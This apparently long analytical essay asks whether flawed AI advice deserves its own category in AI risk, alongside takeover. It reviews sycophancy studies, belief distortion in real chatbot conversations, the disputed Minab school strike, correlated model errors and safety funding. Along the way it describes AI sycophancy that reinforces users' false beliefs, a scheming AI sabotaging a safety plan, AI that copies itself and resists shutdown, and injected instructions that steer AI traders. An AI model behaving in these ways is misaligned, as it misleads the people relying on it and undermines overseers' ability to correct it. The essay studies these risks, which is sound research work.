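Flattery could also discourage people from testing their own ideas. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to try to discover a hidden rule with help from an AI. The AI either behaved as usual or gave feedback designed to support or challenge their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe.

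Warning people that an AI may flatter them doesn't seem to protect them much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the AI slightly less than people who saw no banner, but were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, but the banner changed people's opinion of the AI more than the AI's influence on them. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on either.

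### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from everyday use of Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

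Severe potential to distort reality was the most common serious problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. Another category covered 0.018% of conversations, in which people had typically sent a message the AI wrote for them and then regretted it. These rates are low, but at a rate of 0.048%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 cases of distorted belief daily.

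The AI usually agreed with a false belief the user already suspected was true, for example that relatives or the police were spying on them. It rarely invented the belief. Some users ended relationships, confronted the supposed conspirators or moved home as a result. Most of those who had acted on such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these harms more favourably than average, which fits Cheng and colleagues' experimental findings.

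Sharma and colleagues describe their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound, because the figures miss anyone who acts on bad advice and never returns to the chat. For harm through advice in general, the undercount is probably much larger, because the researchers screened out purely technical conversations and an official who copies a wrong figure into a briefing has no reason to mention it to the chatbot. However, the AI raters may have mistaken some role-play or exaggeration for sincere belief, which would inflate the figures.

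### The school strike at Minab

The most serious real case that might count as harm through AI advice is disputed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. At least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12, according to the UN and Iranian counts reported in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

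The US military was choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images with other intelligence and ranks possible targets. At the time, it included Anthropic's Claude. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Press reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound, but a wall had separated the two by 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, and that the note never reached the commanders.

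Reports differ on how much AI contributed. In March, former military officials told Semafor that the fault lay with people who had failed to update the data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Militaries can also make terrible mistakes without a system like Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) recalls earlier US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

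Later reports give AI a larger role. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which summarises the *Washington Post*, Pentagon investigators found that excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike. Military staff had apparently expected Maven to spot old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for supplying the data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was the cause.

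Both accounts could be true. If so, staff relied on a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for, and took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. That would be an error of omission, which the trials with deliberately wrong suggestions don't measure.

It is still unclear whether Maven or Claude recommended the school as a target, or whether anyone verified the target before the strike. The Decoder notes that US forces have an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, and that nobody has confirmed whether they used it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting doesn't show an AI deciding to attack a school. The Associated Press (2026) found still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, and *Newsweek* reported in late November that the Pentagon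 had not released its findings.

If Maven recommended the site because of the old record, and officers approved it in good faith, Minab is a case of harm through AI advice. If officers took the target from the database themselves and Maven only helped them work faster, it is a more familiar intelligence failure. Even then, speed could have mattered. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. With so few people involved, someone may be less likely to notice a playground in a satellite image.

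### From single errors to a wider failure

None of these studies can show that individual errors add up to a civilisation-wide failure. Most test one person making a short series of decisions alone. Many people work on a government plan, and journalists, opposition parties and other countries may examine it too. These extra readers might catch errors that a single doctor would miss, or each might assume that someone else had checked.

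The number of errors also matters less than how they are connected. If 48,000 people a day come to believe something false about their own lives, many may suffer, but their mistakes mostly stay separate. A civilisation-scale failure would require many powerful institutions to make the same mistake, or one to make a mistake with enormous consequences. The trials don't measure how often a model gives many governments the same wrong answer, or how many governments would act on it.

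Larger trials would still cover only mistakes that experts can recognise, because researchers have to know the right diagnosis before they can mark another as wrong. The trials couldn't include a mistake that the experts themselves would make, and a very large failure might well begin with one.

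## Can bad advice cause harm that cannot be undone?

Bad advice can cause permanent harm because people can't reverse some decisions, however quickly they discover the mistake. It is much harder to show that the harm could be existential unless an AI takeover follows. The best reason for keeping takeover at the centre of AI safety is that people can correct mistakes, while an AI that resists correction might keep its power forever.

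### The argument from permanence

The argument runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe is existential only if humanity never recovers from it.
2. People recover from mistakes, even very costly ones, as long as nothing is working against them.
3. A power-seeking AI would work against them, for example by hiding, copying itself or disabling anyone who tried to stop it.
4. Wrong advice does none of these things.
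5. Takeover is therefore a plausible existential risk, and wrong advice by itself is not.

Carlsmith contrasts an adversarial AI with planes and nuclear plants, which can be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are. When a bridge fails, the damage doesn't spread, and engineers learn from it, which is how most technologies became safe. A power-seeking AI leaves much less room for trial and error, because it may become harder to stop as its power grows. DeepMind's reviewers had a similar doubt about failures without an adversary.

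The definition requires that humanity never recover, but that doesn't imply an adversary. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would make recovery impossible without resisting anybody.

The claim that people recover from mistakes is the weakest part of the argument. To correct a mistake, people have to notice it, still be able to reverse it, and agree to do so. Carlsmith's comparison with climate change shows how agreement can fail. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. He uses this to argue that warnings may not stop people from deploying dangerous AI. Because carbon dioxide has no aims, the example also shows that a harm can continue for decades after its discovery without an adversary of the kind he fears. It doesn't show that such a harm would be permanent.

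Acting on wrong advice can have effects that resist correction, even though the advice itself does not. For example, a released organism may spread, a rival army may fire back, or an agency founded on a mistake may defend its budget.

The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, which is that wrong advice needs something else to make its effects permanent.

### Releasing a more powerful system

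A company can withdraw a faulty product, but it might not be able to withdraw an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. If the company released that AI because an earlier AI had given it a flawed safety plan, as in Wentworth's scenario, then bad advice caused the takeover.

Carlsmith considers a plan in which developers build fairly safe AIs and ask them how to make stronger ones safe. He warns that this "might just not work", because the AIs might not have an adequate plan either. Developers might then build more capable AIs and ask again, until they reach the limit of what they can keep safe.

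Most of the argument from permanence still holds for this route, since the harm lasts only because the new AI resists correction. Adding this route to an estimate of takeover risk as a separate danger would also be a mistake, because Carlsmith's estimate already includes systems that people deploy in the false belief that they are safe. But the best chance to prevent this kind of takeover comes before the new AI exists, when someone could still find the flaw in the plan.

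### Starting a major war

A government can't recall a nuclear missile after learning that the warning behind the launch was false. Suppose an AI analyses satellite and sonar data and wrongly tells a president that a rival has located all of her country's missile submarines. She believes the country is about to lose its ability to retaliate, so she strikes first. Other advisers might have exposed the error if she had waited.

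In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) describe the danger behind this example. AI surveillance could expose weapons that a state had considered secure, which would weaken nuclear deterrence. They are concerned about AI that really can find the weapons, but a false report could have the same effect on a government that believed it.

A catastrophe that kills many people is the clearest case of irreversible harm through AI advice, because no AI has to gain power for it to happen. It might not be existential, because although the dead cannot be brought back, the survivors might rebuild, even if it took centuries.

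Liu and colleagues treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes society more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between the two. On this view, a war that a healthy civilisation would survive might destroy a weakened one.

### Fixing institutions or values in place

People change laws and constitutions fairly often, so the effects of bad advice about them usually aren't permanent unless something keeps the resulting institutions in place. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes two things that might. One is extreme concentration of power, where a small group uses autonomous armies and surveillance to stay in charge. The other is systemic control loss, where organisations hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets, and any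 group that stops using them falls behind, as in Part I of Christiano's story.

Bad advice could lead to either outcome. For example, a parliament might agree to automate its courts and police for the length of an emergency because an AI had honestly but wrongly predicted that the change would be easy to reverse.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world in which AI systems had together become much more powerful than humans. He explained that humans might eventually be unable to roll back changes like this because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world wouldn't want them rolled back.

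Whether systemic control loss counts as an AI takeover depends on the definition. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) includes any outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future, and that would cover it. If takeover means gaining control against humanity's will, it begins only when people try to take control back and fail. A human dictatorship that relies on obedient AI isn't an AI takeover under either definition. It might be the best example of an existential catastrophe that starts with bad advice and doesn't require AI to rebel, although the dictator then becomes the adversary.

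Beliefs and values could also become fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn from what people write, people pick up beliefs from the models, and later models learn those beliefs. The paper proposes that a population could eventually converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence would hardly shift. It supports this with simulations and with data showing sudden, sustained drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. The data are consistent with a feedback loop, but people can also converge on true beliefs, and the drops may not be permanent.

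### Losing the ability to notice error

Suppose agriculture ministries rely on an AI's soil forecasts for thirty years, and close the field stations that measured the soil because the forecasts seem just as good. The forecasts are then the only record, so if they start to go wrong, nobody has anything to compare them with. Losing that comparison does no harm by itself, but it could make any other mistake last much longer.

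*What failure looks like* adds that success with small problems could leave people unprepared for large ones. Society may not respond seriously to the risk until it gets a clear warning, and if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would have given them that warning.

However, a harm large enough to be existential should be hard to miss. Farmers would see their empty fields regardless of the forecasts. The remaining possibilities are that the harm becomes visible only after it is too late to reverse, or that it never looks like a disaster, as when a civilisation settles for far less than it could have achieved. The second fits the definition of existential catastrophe, but it would be very difficult to distinguish from the ordinary disappointments of history.

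This route can also end in AI takeover. A power-seeking AI would succeed more easily in the world Christiano describes, where few people understand the most important fields. People might create such a world without that AI's help, by trusting good advice for too long.

### The case for a risk below 0.1%

One critic puts the chance that either story in *What failure looks like* leads to an existential event at less than 0.1%. The critic reads both as stories about things breaking, not about an AI deliberately taking over. Isolated peoples in the Amazon would survive the failure of technology they don't use, and other people could fall back on simpler methods. To be existential, a collapse would also have to be permanent, but breakdowns rarely are, and the world recovered from the fall of Rome in roughly a thousand years. A lasting dystopia would need a great deal of coordination, which a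 collection of failing systems is unlikely to provide.

The critic gives four more specific reasons:

- Each AI is far from being able to take over by itself. Otherwise, one would probably have tried before these stories had time to unfold.
- Each AI runs only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%.
- The AIs have different goals because they work for different organisations, so they mostly won't want to coordinate.
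- Organisations adopt them at different times, probably years apart, which allows people to learn from the first failures.

These are good reasons to expect failures to stay separate, but they are less convincing for advice. An AI with no direct control over anything can still advise powerful people, so its share of control doesn't limit the damage. AIs can also make the same mistake without coordinating. Governments may adopt AI years apart, but they could still all consult the same new model in the week a disease appears.

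One reader objected on other grounds, pointing out that species usually die out because a more powerful species changes their surroundings, not because it hunts them down. The reader argued that public outcry might stop an AI-run company from using up the oxygen early on, but not after people had lost real control of the media and government. The critic agreed that extinction is more often a side effect, but expected people to see the danger and ban such uses well in advance. Another reader put the chance of human extinction in these stories at about 90%. The estimates are so far apart that neither is worth much without the reasoning behind it.

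The readers assume in their objections that AI systems already hold most of the power. The objections therefore support the view that a gradual takeover could be deadly, but do little to show that honest mistakes could be. The critic's point about recovery is still the most serious challenge to the claim about honest mistakes.

### Many smaller harms

One answer to this challenge is Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, that smaller disruptions can build up until one more shock causes a permanent collapse. She imagines the world of 2040, after years of manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and lost rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the media can't agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

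Most of the harm in this scenario comes from malice or economic change. The error cascades Kasirzadeh describes are closer to bad advice. In these cascades, other systems build on one AI's flawed output and amplify the mistake.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could become global, and a global collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours to help with recovery. But her reply doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild by themselves, and the world did recover from the worst disruption of Covid.

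Bales similarly argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. The harms interact mainly because some weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and repeated emergencies can exhaust public institutions. Wealthy people may be too well protected to see a reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

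Bales answers the question of permanence better, because he describes what the crisis could lead to. The outcomes he describes include concentrated power, systemic loss of control and an ordinary AI takeover. He thinks a takeover would be easier during a polycrisis (his term for these interacting harms), because AI systems might already hold much of the power and people would be less able to recognise an attempt and organise against it. A less capable AI could then succeed, and an AI with less desire for power could think the attempt worth the risk. In a footnote, he adds that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

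He wants to show only that this is plausible enough to study, so he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. He doesn't list honest but wrong advice among the harms, although his category of accidents could include it. It would fit easily into his account, since a government that follows a bad epidemic plan uses up money and public trust that it will need for the next emergency. But in both accounts, bad advice is at most one contributor among many. Where there is an explanation of why the damage would last, it is usually that rulers, competition or AI systems obstruct recovery.

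### A thousand decisions

Even if each decision is very unlikely to end in disaster, the risk can add up. Suppose governments and companies make 1,000 major decisions on AI advice, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. These numbers are only illustrative. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose instead that all the advisers share one flaw, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that circumstances expose it and all 1,000 decisions end in disaster. The average number of disasters is still 0.1, but they would all happen at once.

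| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of disasters | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than one in a quadrillion | 0.01% |

A shared flaw is more likely than independent errors to cause no disasters at all. Independent errors are therefore the greater danger if a single disaster would be enough to end civilisation, as the release of a hostile superintelligence might. But if the world can recover from a few disasters and not from hundreds at once, the shared flaw is far worse. For example, a country that ruins its wheat with an engineered bacterium can buy grain from its neighbours unless they released the same bacterium.

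Real advisers fall somewhere between these extremes, and there is good evidence that their errors are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The errors of each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the study was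 too small to rule it out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and may be less inclined than most people to defer to AI.

Shared errors lead to shared disasters only if people act on them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns of a possible "monoculture of advice", and says whether it develops depends on conditions such as how few companies supply the models, how much the answers vary between users and how closely people follow the advice. Ministries could use the same model without making the same mistake if they ask different questions about different soils.

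### Would better AI find the errors?

A natural reply is that later AI will be better at finding and repairing mistakes, so damage that looks permanent today may not be. This is a strong reply for many kinds of harm. For example, a future model might discover that the bacterium survives in the roots of wild grasses, and then design a way to get rid of it.

Checking advice with another AI is less reliable if that AI shares the flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. According to the paper, counting providers can therefore overstate how independent the models are.

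Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that shows why adding more advisers may not solve this. In simplified form, if N advisers have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then:

variance of their average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Even with an unlimited number of such models, about half the variance of a single model would have remained. The correlation was also higher between more capable models.

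They then simulated a market. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the true value. In another version, every trader also read insistent comments that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. Adding AI traders then made prices less accurate, and with only AI traders the average error was five to seven times the baseline. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures obedience. But it also shows how agreement between capable models can become a weakness when they all rely on the same bad information.

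Even a better AI that reasoned perfectly could not always undo the harm from bad advice. It can't recall a launched missile or recover soil measurements that nobody took. It may identify a mistake that people refuse to correct because they profit from it. If the mistake was to release a dangerous AI, a more capable successor could make things worse.

People can sometimes provide the independent check that another model can't. In Spiro's study, the combined forecasts of the Metaculus community had an error score of 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161). The models he tested are now old, and they saw only each question and its background, so newer models may do much better. But human forecasters are useful as a check partly because they make different mistakes, and their mistakes will differ less if they all consult the same AI first.

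## How would research priorities change if advice had its own place?

Giving flawed advice its own category in classifications of AI risk would shift some research from AI systems' goals to whether people can tell when their advice is wrong. People would still need research on takeover, and much existing work serves both purposes. The change would most help a few subjects that the takeover arguments give little reason to study, such as how to keep human experts who can check an AI's work without its help.

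### Four questions about a case

Harm through advice covers everything from a chatbot's laboratory tips to a plan for superintelligence, so a single new heading wouldn't tell anyone what to work on. Four questions divide it more usefully:

1. Who takes the decisive action, a person or the AI?
2. Does the flaw serve an aim of the AI's own?
3. Can people check the output before they use it?
4. Can they reverse the harm afterwards?

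The questions about who acts and whether the flaw serves an aim show whether a case is harm through advice, a possible step towards takeover, or both. Those about checking and reversal show how much the case needs new research.

| Case | Who acts? | Does the flaw serve the AI's aim? | Checkable before use? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol for the laboratory frogs | A scientist | No | Yes, easily | No, if the frogs had died |
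| Epidemic plan | Cabinet | No | Partly | The policy, but not the deaths |
| Flattering river reports | Investor | No, they only score well | Yes, with independent samples | Mostly |
| Soil bacterium | Ministries | No | Partly, in trials | No |
| Flawed plan for making superintelligence safe | Company | No | Hardly | No |
| The same plan, sabotaged by a scheming AI | Company | Yes | Hardly | No |
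| Airport gates that let infected travellers through | AI | No | Yes, in tests | Partly |
| AI that copies itself and resists shutdown | AI | Yes | Partly, in tests | Perhaps not |

The honest safety plan and the sabotaged one differ only in whether the flaw serves an aim, which the company reading them couldn't see. A better way to check the plan would help in both cases, while a test for scheming would help only with the sabotaged one. The frog and bacterium cases also involve the same kind of mistake, but only the bacterium calls for much research, because a scientist can look up what ethanol does to a frog.

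The classification works badly for Part I of Christiano's story, in which thousands of companies, voters and officials rely on slightly misleading reports and no single decision does the damage. People could check almost any one report and reverse almost any one decision, but not all of them together. Anyone who scored the cases one at a time would find many minor problems and miss that society was losing control of its future. Someone would have to assess the whole system, for example by asking how many institutions could still detect a mistake without AI.

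### Research that serves both routes

Training AI to be honest is the clearest example of work that would help against both plotting and bad advice. Chen and colleagues count an AI as deceptive if, under pressure, it says something it knows to be false. An AI trained not to do this would be less able to plot and less likely to reassure a minister with a convenient falsehood. The ten problems in their study included power-seeking and several that make advice worse. In a further experiment on two much larger models, 12 AI agents worked on each model for a week and reduced all ten problems together.

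But honesty doesn't help with sincere mistakes. The AI that approved the soil bacterium told the ministries exactly what it had concluded.

Scalable oversight could help with both lies and sincere mistakes. It means helping people supervise work that they couldn't judge unaided, usually by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue about an answer until they reach one crucial step that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in the existing methods:

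- Some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement. Someone has to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming, and experts may disagree.
- The methods don't say how to put the answers back together when they are uncertain and related. Debate treats a claim like a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption.

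Another approach is to train an AI on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become better at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training can be no better than the existing tests, and that people can't measure how well the skill carries over unless they can already judge the harder task.

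### Research that mainly serves takeover

AI control, tests for scheming, and methods for containing an AI or shutting it down mainly address the risk of AI takeover. They would have revealed no problem with the AI that studied the bacterium. But safeguards built to withstand the worst an AI could do will also stop some accidents.

Shlegeris, who works on control, makes much the same distinction. He counts the problem of getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of his field, but not the same problem with an AI that isn't scheming. He is enthusiastic about work on both and suggests studying them separately, because he expects them to need different techniques. This is some of the best support for giving advice its own place, since it comes from someone who thinks scheming deserves a large share of the effort.

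### Research that mainly serves advice

**Calibrated confidence.** An AI is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If the AI that wrote the epidemic plan had put only 60% on its assumption about symptoms, officials would have had a reason to check it. *Request for Proposals*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), invited work on calibration, with a deadline in early 2026. It also suggested testing whether an AI can explain itself by asking why it gave an answer, changing the factor it cites, and seeing whether the answer changes. But calibration is easiest to measure on questions that come up often and resolve soon, and an irreversible decision may have few precedents.

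To study how to check hard-to-verify work, researchers need hard problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have read the results. They also propose having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second AI would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and the score would depend on how accurate its predictions were. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but a false assumption behind all the old studies could go undetected, because the score depends on matching their conclusions, whether or not those are correct.

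**Independent human expertise.** Recent evidence challenges the case for keeping people involved. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs of their AI agents from ideas by experienced safety researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas did not improve the results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. But people had chosen which problems to study and which benchmarks would define success. The expertise most worth preserving may therefore be the ability to decide what to measure and to notice when a measure no longer tracks what people care about. A ministry could preserve some of this expertise by keeping a few of its soil stations open.

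**Varied advisers.** Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so anyone who consults a second AI needs to know how much its errors overlap with the first's. Bowkis and colleagues add that AIs trained against the same reward model, which scores their answers during training, inherit its biases. They propose testing whether AIs can make sound predictions about sets of related events, and point to a safety-engineering method that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A government buying AI services could test candidate advisers on past problems and choose two that fail on different ones.

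**Tests on real decision-makers.** The experiments on overreliance mostly tested people working alone. Coefficient Giving asked for studies of how much better informed people are after talking to an AI, and Bowkis and colleagues want to compare different team structures and methods of review. A more realistic test would give officials a long crisis plan, several days to review it and the help of their usual staff. Half the teams would receive a plan with a serious error. The results would show how often a whole team catches the error, which matters more for the epidemic case than how often one person does.

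### Where the money and people are

The funder Coefficient Giving expected the market to fix only some of the flaws in AI advice. Companies already have a strong reason to make AI more accurate, and it thought they would reduce invented court cases and other glaring errors but leave many subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales.

It planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the applications it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than planned.

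On the takeover side, Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which works mainly on scheming, runs on a $36 million grant. That is several times what Coefficient Giving planned for a whole programme on sound reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the two sums may cover different periods and AI companies spend their own money on accuracy.

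Other funding is harder to assign to one route. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million.

AI safety is still a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Moving even 30 technical researchers to a neglected subject would therefore be a noticeable change.

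Research on takeover doesn't appear to have crowded out other safety topics in published papers. One count found 2,328 AI safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Only 9 were about control and 34 about scheming and deception, compared with 164 on scalable oversight and 657 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The count misses a lot of safety research because such work often appears only online. It also puts truthfulness and reliability in a separate class outside AI safety, so someone using it to find gaps in safety research could overlook much of the existing work on advice.

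More money may be coming, but Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings, which makes it vulnerable to a crash. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was, if anything, above 10%.

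### A calculation about where to spend

A comment under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the essay in which Wentworth argued that slop is a greater danger than scheming, puts numbers on the choice. In the early phase, an AI of roughly human ability has a 10% chance of scheming successfully. If humanity gets through that, the late phase begins, in which superintelligence has a 99% chance of ending in disaster. The overall chance of survival is:

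0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%

The commenter assumes that each billion dollars adds one unit to the log-odds of surviving the phase that receives it. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the logarithm of that number. With natural logarithms, adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The first billion then has these effects:

- **If it goes to the early phase**, the odds of surviving that phase rise from 9 to about 24.5, and the chance from 90% to 96.1%. Overall survival rises from 0.90% to 0.96%, a gain of about 0.06 percentage points.
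- **If it goes to the late phase**, the odds rise from 1/99 to 2.72/99, and the chance from 1% to 2.7%. Overall survival rises from 0.90% to 2.4%, a gain of about 1.5 percentage points.

The commenter used rounder figures, which roughly double the odds, and got gains of 0.05 and 0.9 points. The late phase has a much larger gain with either set of figures. The commenter still concluded that people should spend billions on both, because both are very cost-efficient, and so disagreed with Wentworth's case against control.

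A general rule lies behind these results. Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances of surviving the two phases, so that overall survival is S = s₁s₂. If x₁ is the log-odds of surviving the early phase, then s₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x₁), and a small increase in x₁ raises s₁ at the rate s₁(1 − s₁). Therefore:

dS/dx₁ = s₁(1 − s₁)s₂ = S(1 − s₁)

By the same reasoning, dS/dx₂ = S(1 − s₂). Extra work on either phase raises the overall chance of survival at a rate equal to that chance multiplied by the phase's chance of failure. With risks of 10% in the early phase and 99% in the late phase, the first dollar does about ten times as much good in the late phase. A whole billion does about 25 times as much good there, because returns shrink in the early phase as its risk falls, while in the late phase they grow at first.

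The rule also shows how to divide a larger budget. All the money should go to the late phase until its risk has fallen to 10%, which takes about $6.8 billion, and after that the two phases should get equal shares. Changing the risks changes the answer a great deal:

| Early risk | Late risk | Gain from $1 billion on the early phase | Gain from $1 billion on the late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.06 points | 1.5 points |
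| 10% | 50% | 3.0 points | 20.8 points |
| 10% | 10% | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 30% | 10% | 14.7 points | 4.3 points |

The costs matter as much as the risks. If a billion dollars improves the log-odds ten times as much in the early phase as in the late phase, the late phase's advantage disappears at the margin, even with a 99% risk. This could well be true, because researchers can already experiment on systems like the early AIs, while nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. It is generous to assume that a billion dollars would nearly triple the chance of solving such a problem.

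The phases may also affect each other. Suppose each unit of progress on early scheming also adds a tenth of a unit of progress in the late phase, because people get more useful work out of AIs that aren't sabotaging it. The value of early work is then proportional to 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.20. That is twice the earlier figure but still about a fifth of the value of late work.

None of this directly shows how much effort flawed advice deserves, because the late phase includes other problems too. To separate out advice, suppose that surviving the late phase requires someone to find a safety plan that works, which has a 5% chance, and the company to reject every plan that doesn't, which has a 20% chance. Multiplying these invented figures gives the same 1%. Under the rule, the values of work on early scheming, finding a plan and rejecting bad plans are then in the ratio 0.10 to 0.95 to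 0.80. On these numbers, learning to reject bad plans deserves nearly as much attention as finding a good one, and far more than early scheming. But if the company would go ahead whether or not it had a plan it believed in, better checking would achieve nothing.

### Could solving the obvious problems make things worse?

Dai argued in November 2025 that successful research on some safety problems may do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI until the problem is solved. They don't see or don't understand an illegible problem, so they may release the AI before anyone solves that problem. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

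Suppose a company's leaders understand scheming and won't release a new AI until their researchers have ruled it out. The leaders don't realise that nobody can yet properly check the AI's safety research, a problem that will take until 2030 to solve. If the researchers rule out scheming in 2028, the company releases the AI two years too early, but if they take until 2031, both problems are solved before release.

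Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible to leaders is almost as good as solving it. He also warns that once leaders can see the problem, further work on it may start to do harm if other problems remain hidden. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concentrates too much on one danger, takeover by misaligned AI. If someone then announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no remaining reason to hold back, even though other serious problems might be unsolved.

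A cabinet can easily picture an AI that escapes, but it sees no sign of danger in a wrong answer that looks right. This is a strong reason to give advice its own place in classifications of AI risk. Dai's companion list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes AI unintentionally manipulating people, which is close to flawed advice.

The most damaging objection is that leaders may not delay a release even for problems they understand. One reader noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into releasing systems with a known and substantial chance of disaster. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do delay a release. His argument then remains valid, but if very few problems delay a release, solving them speeds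 up releases very little, and making other problems visible may not help much either.

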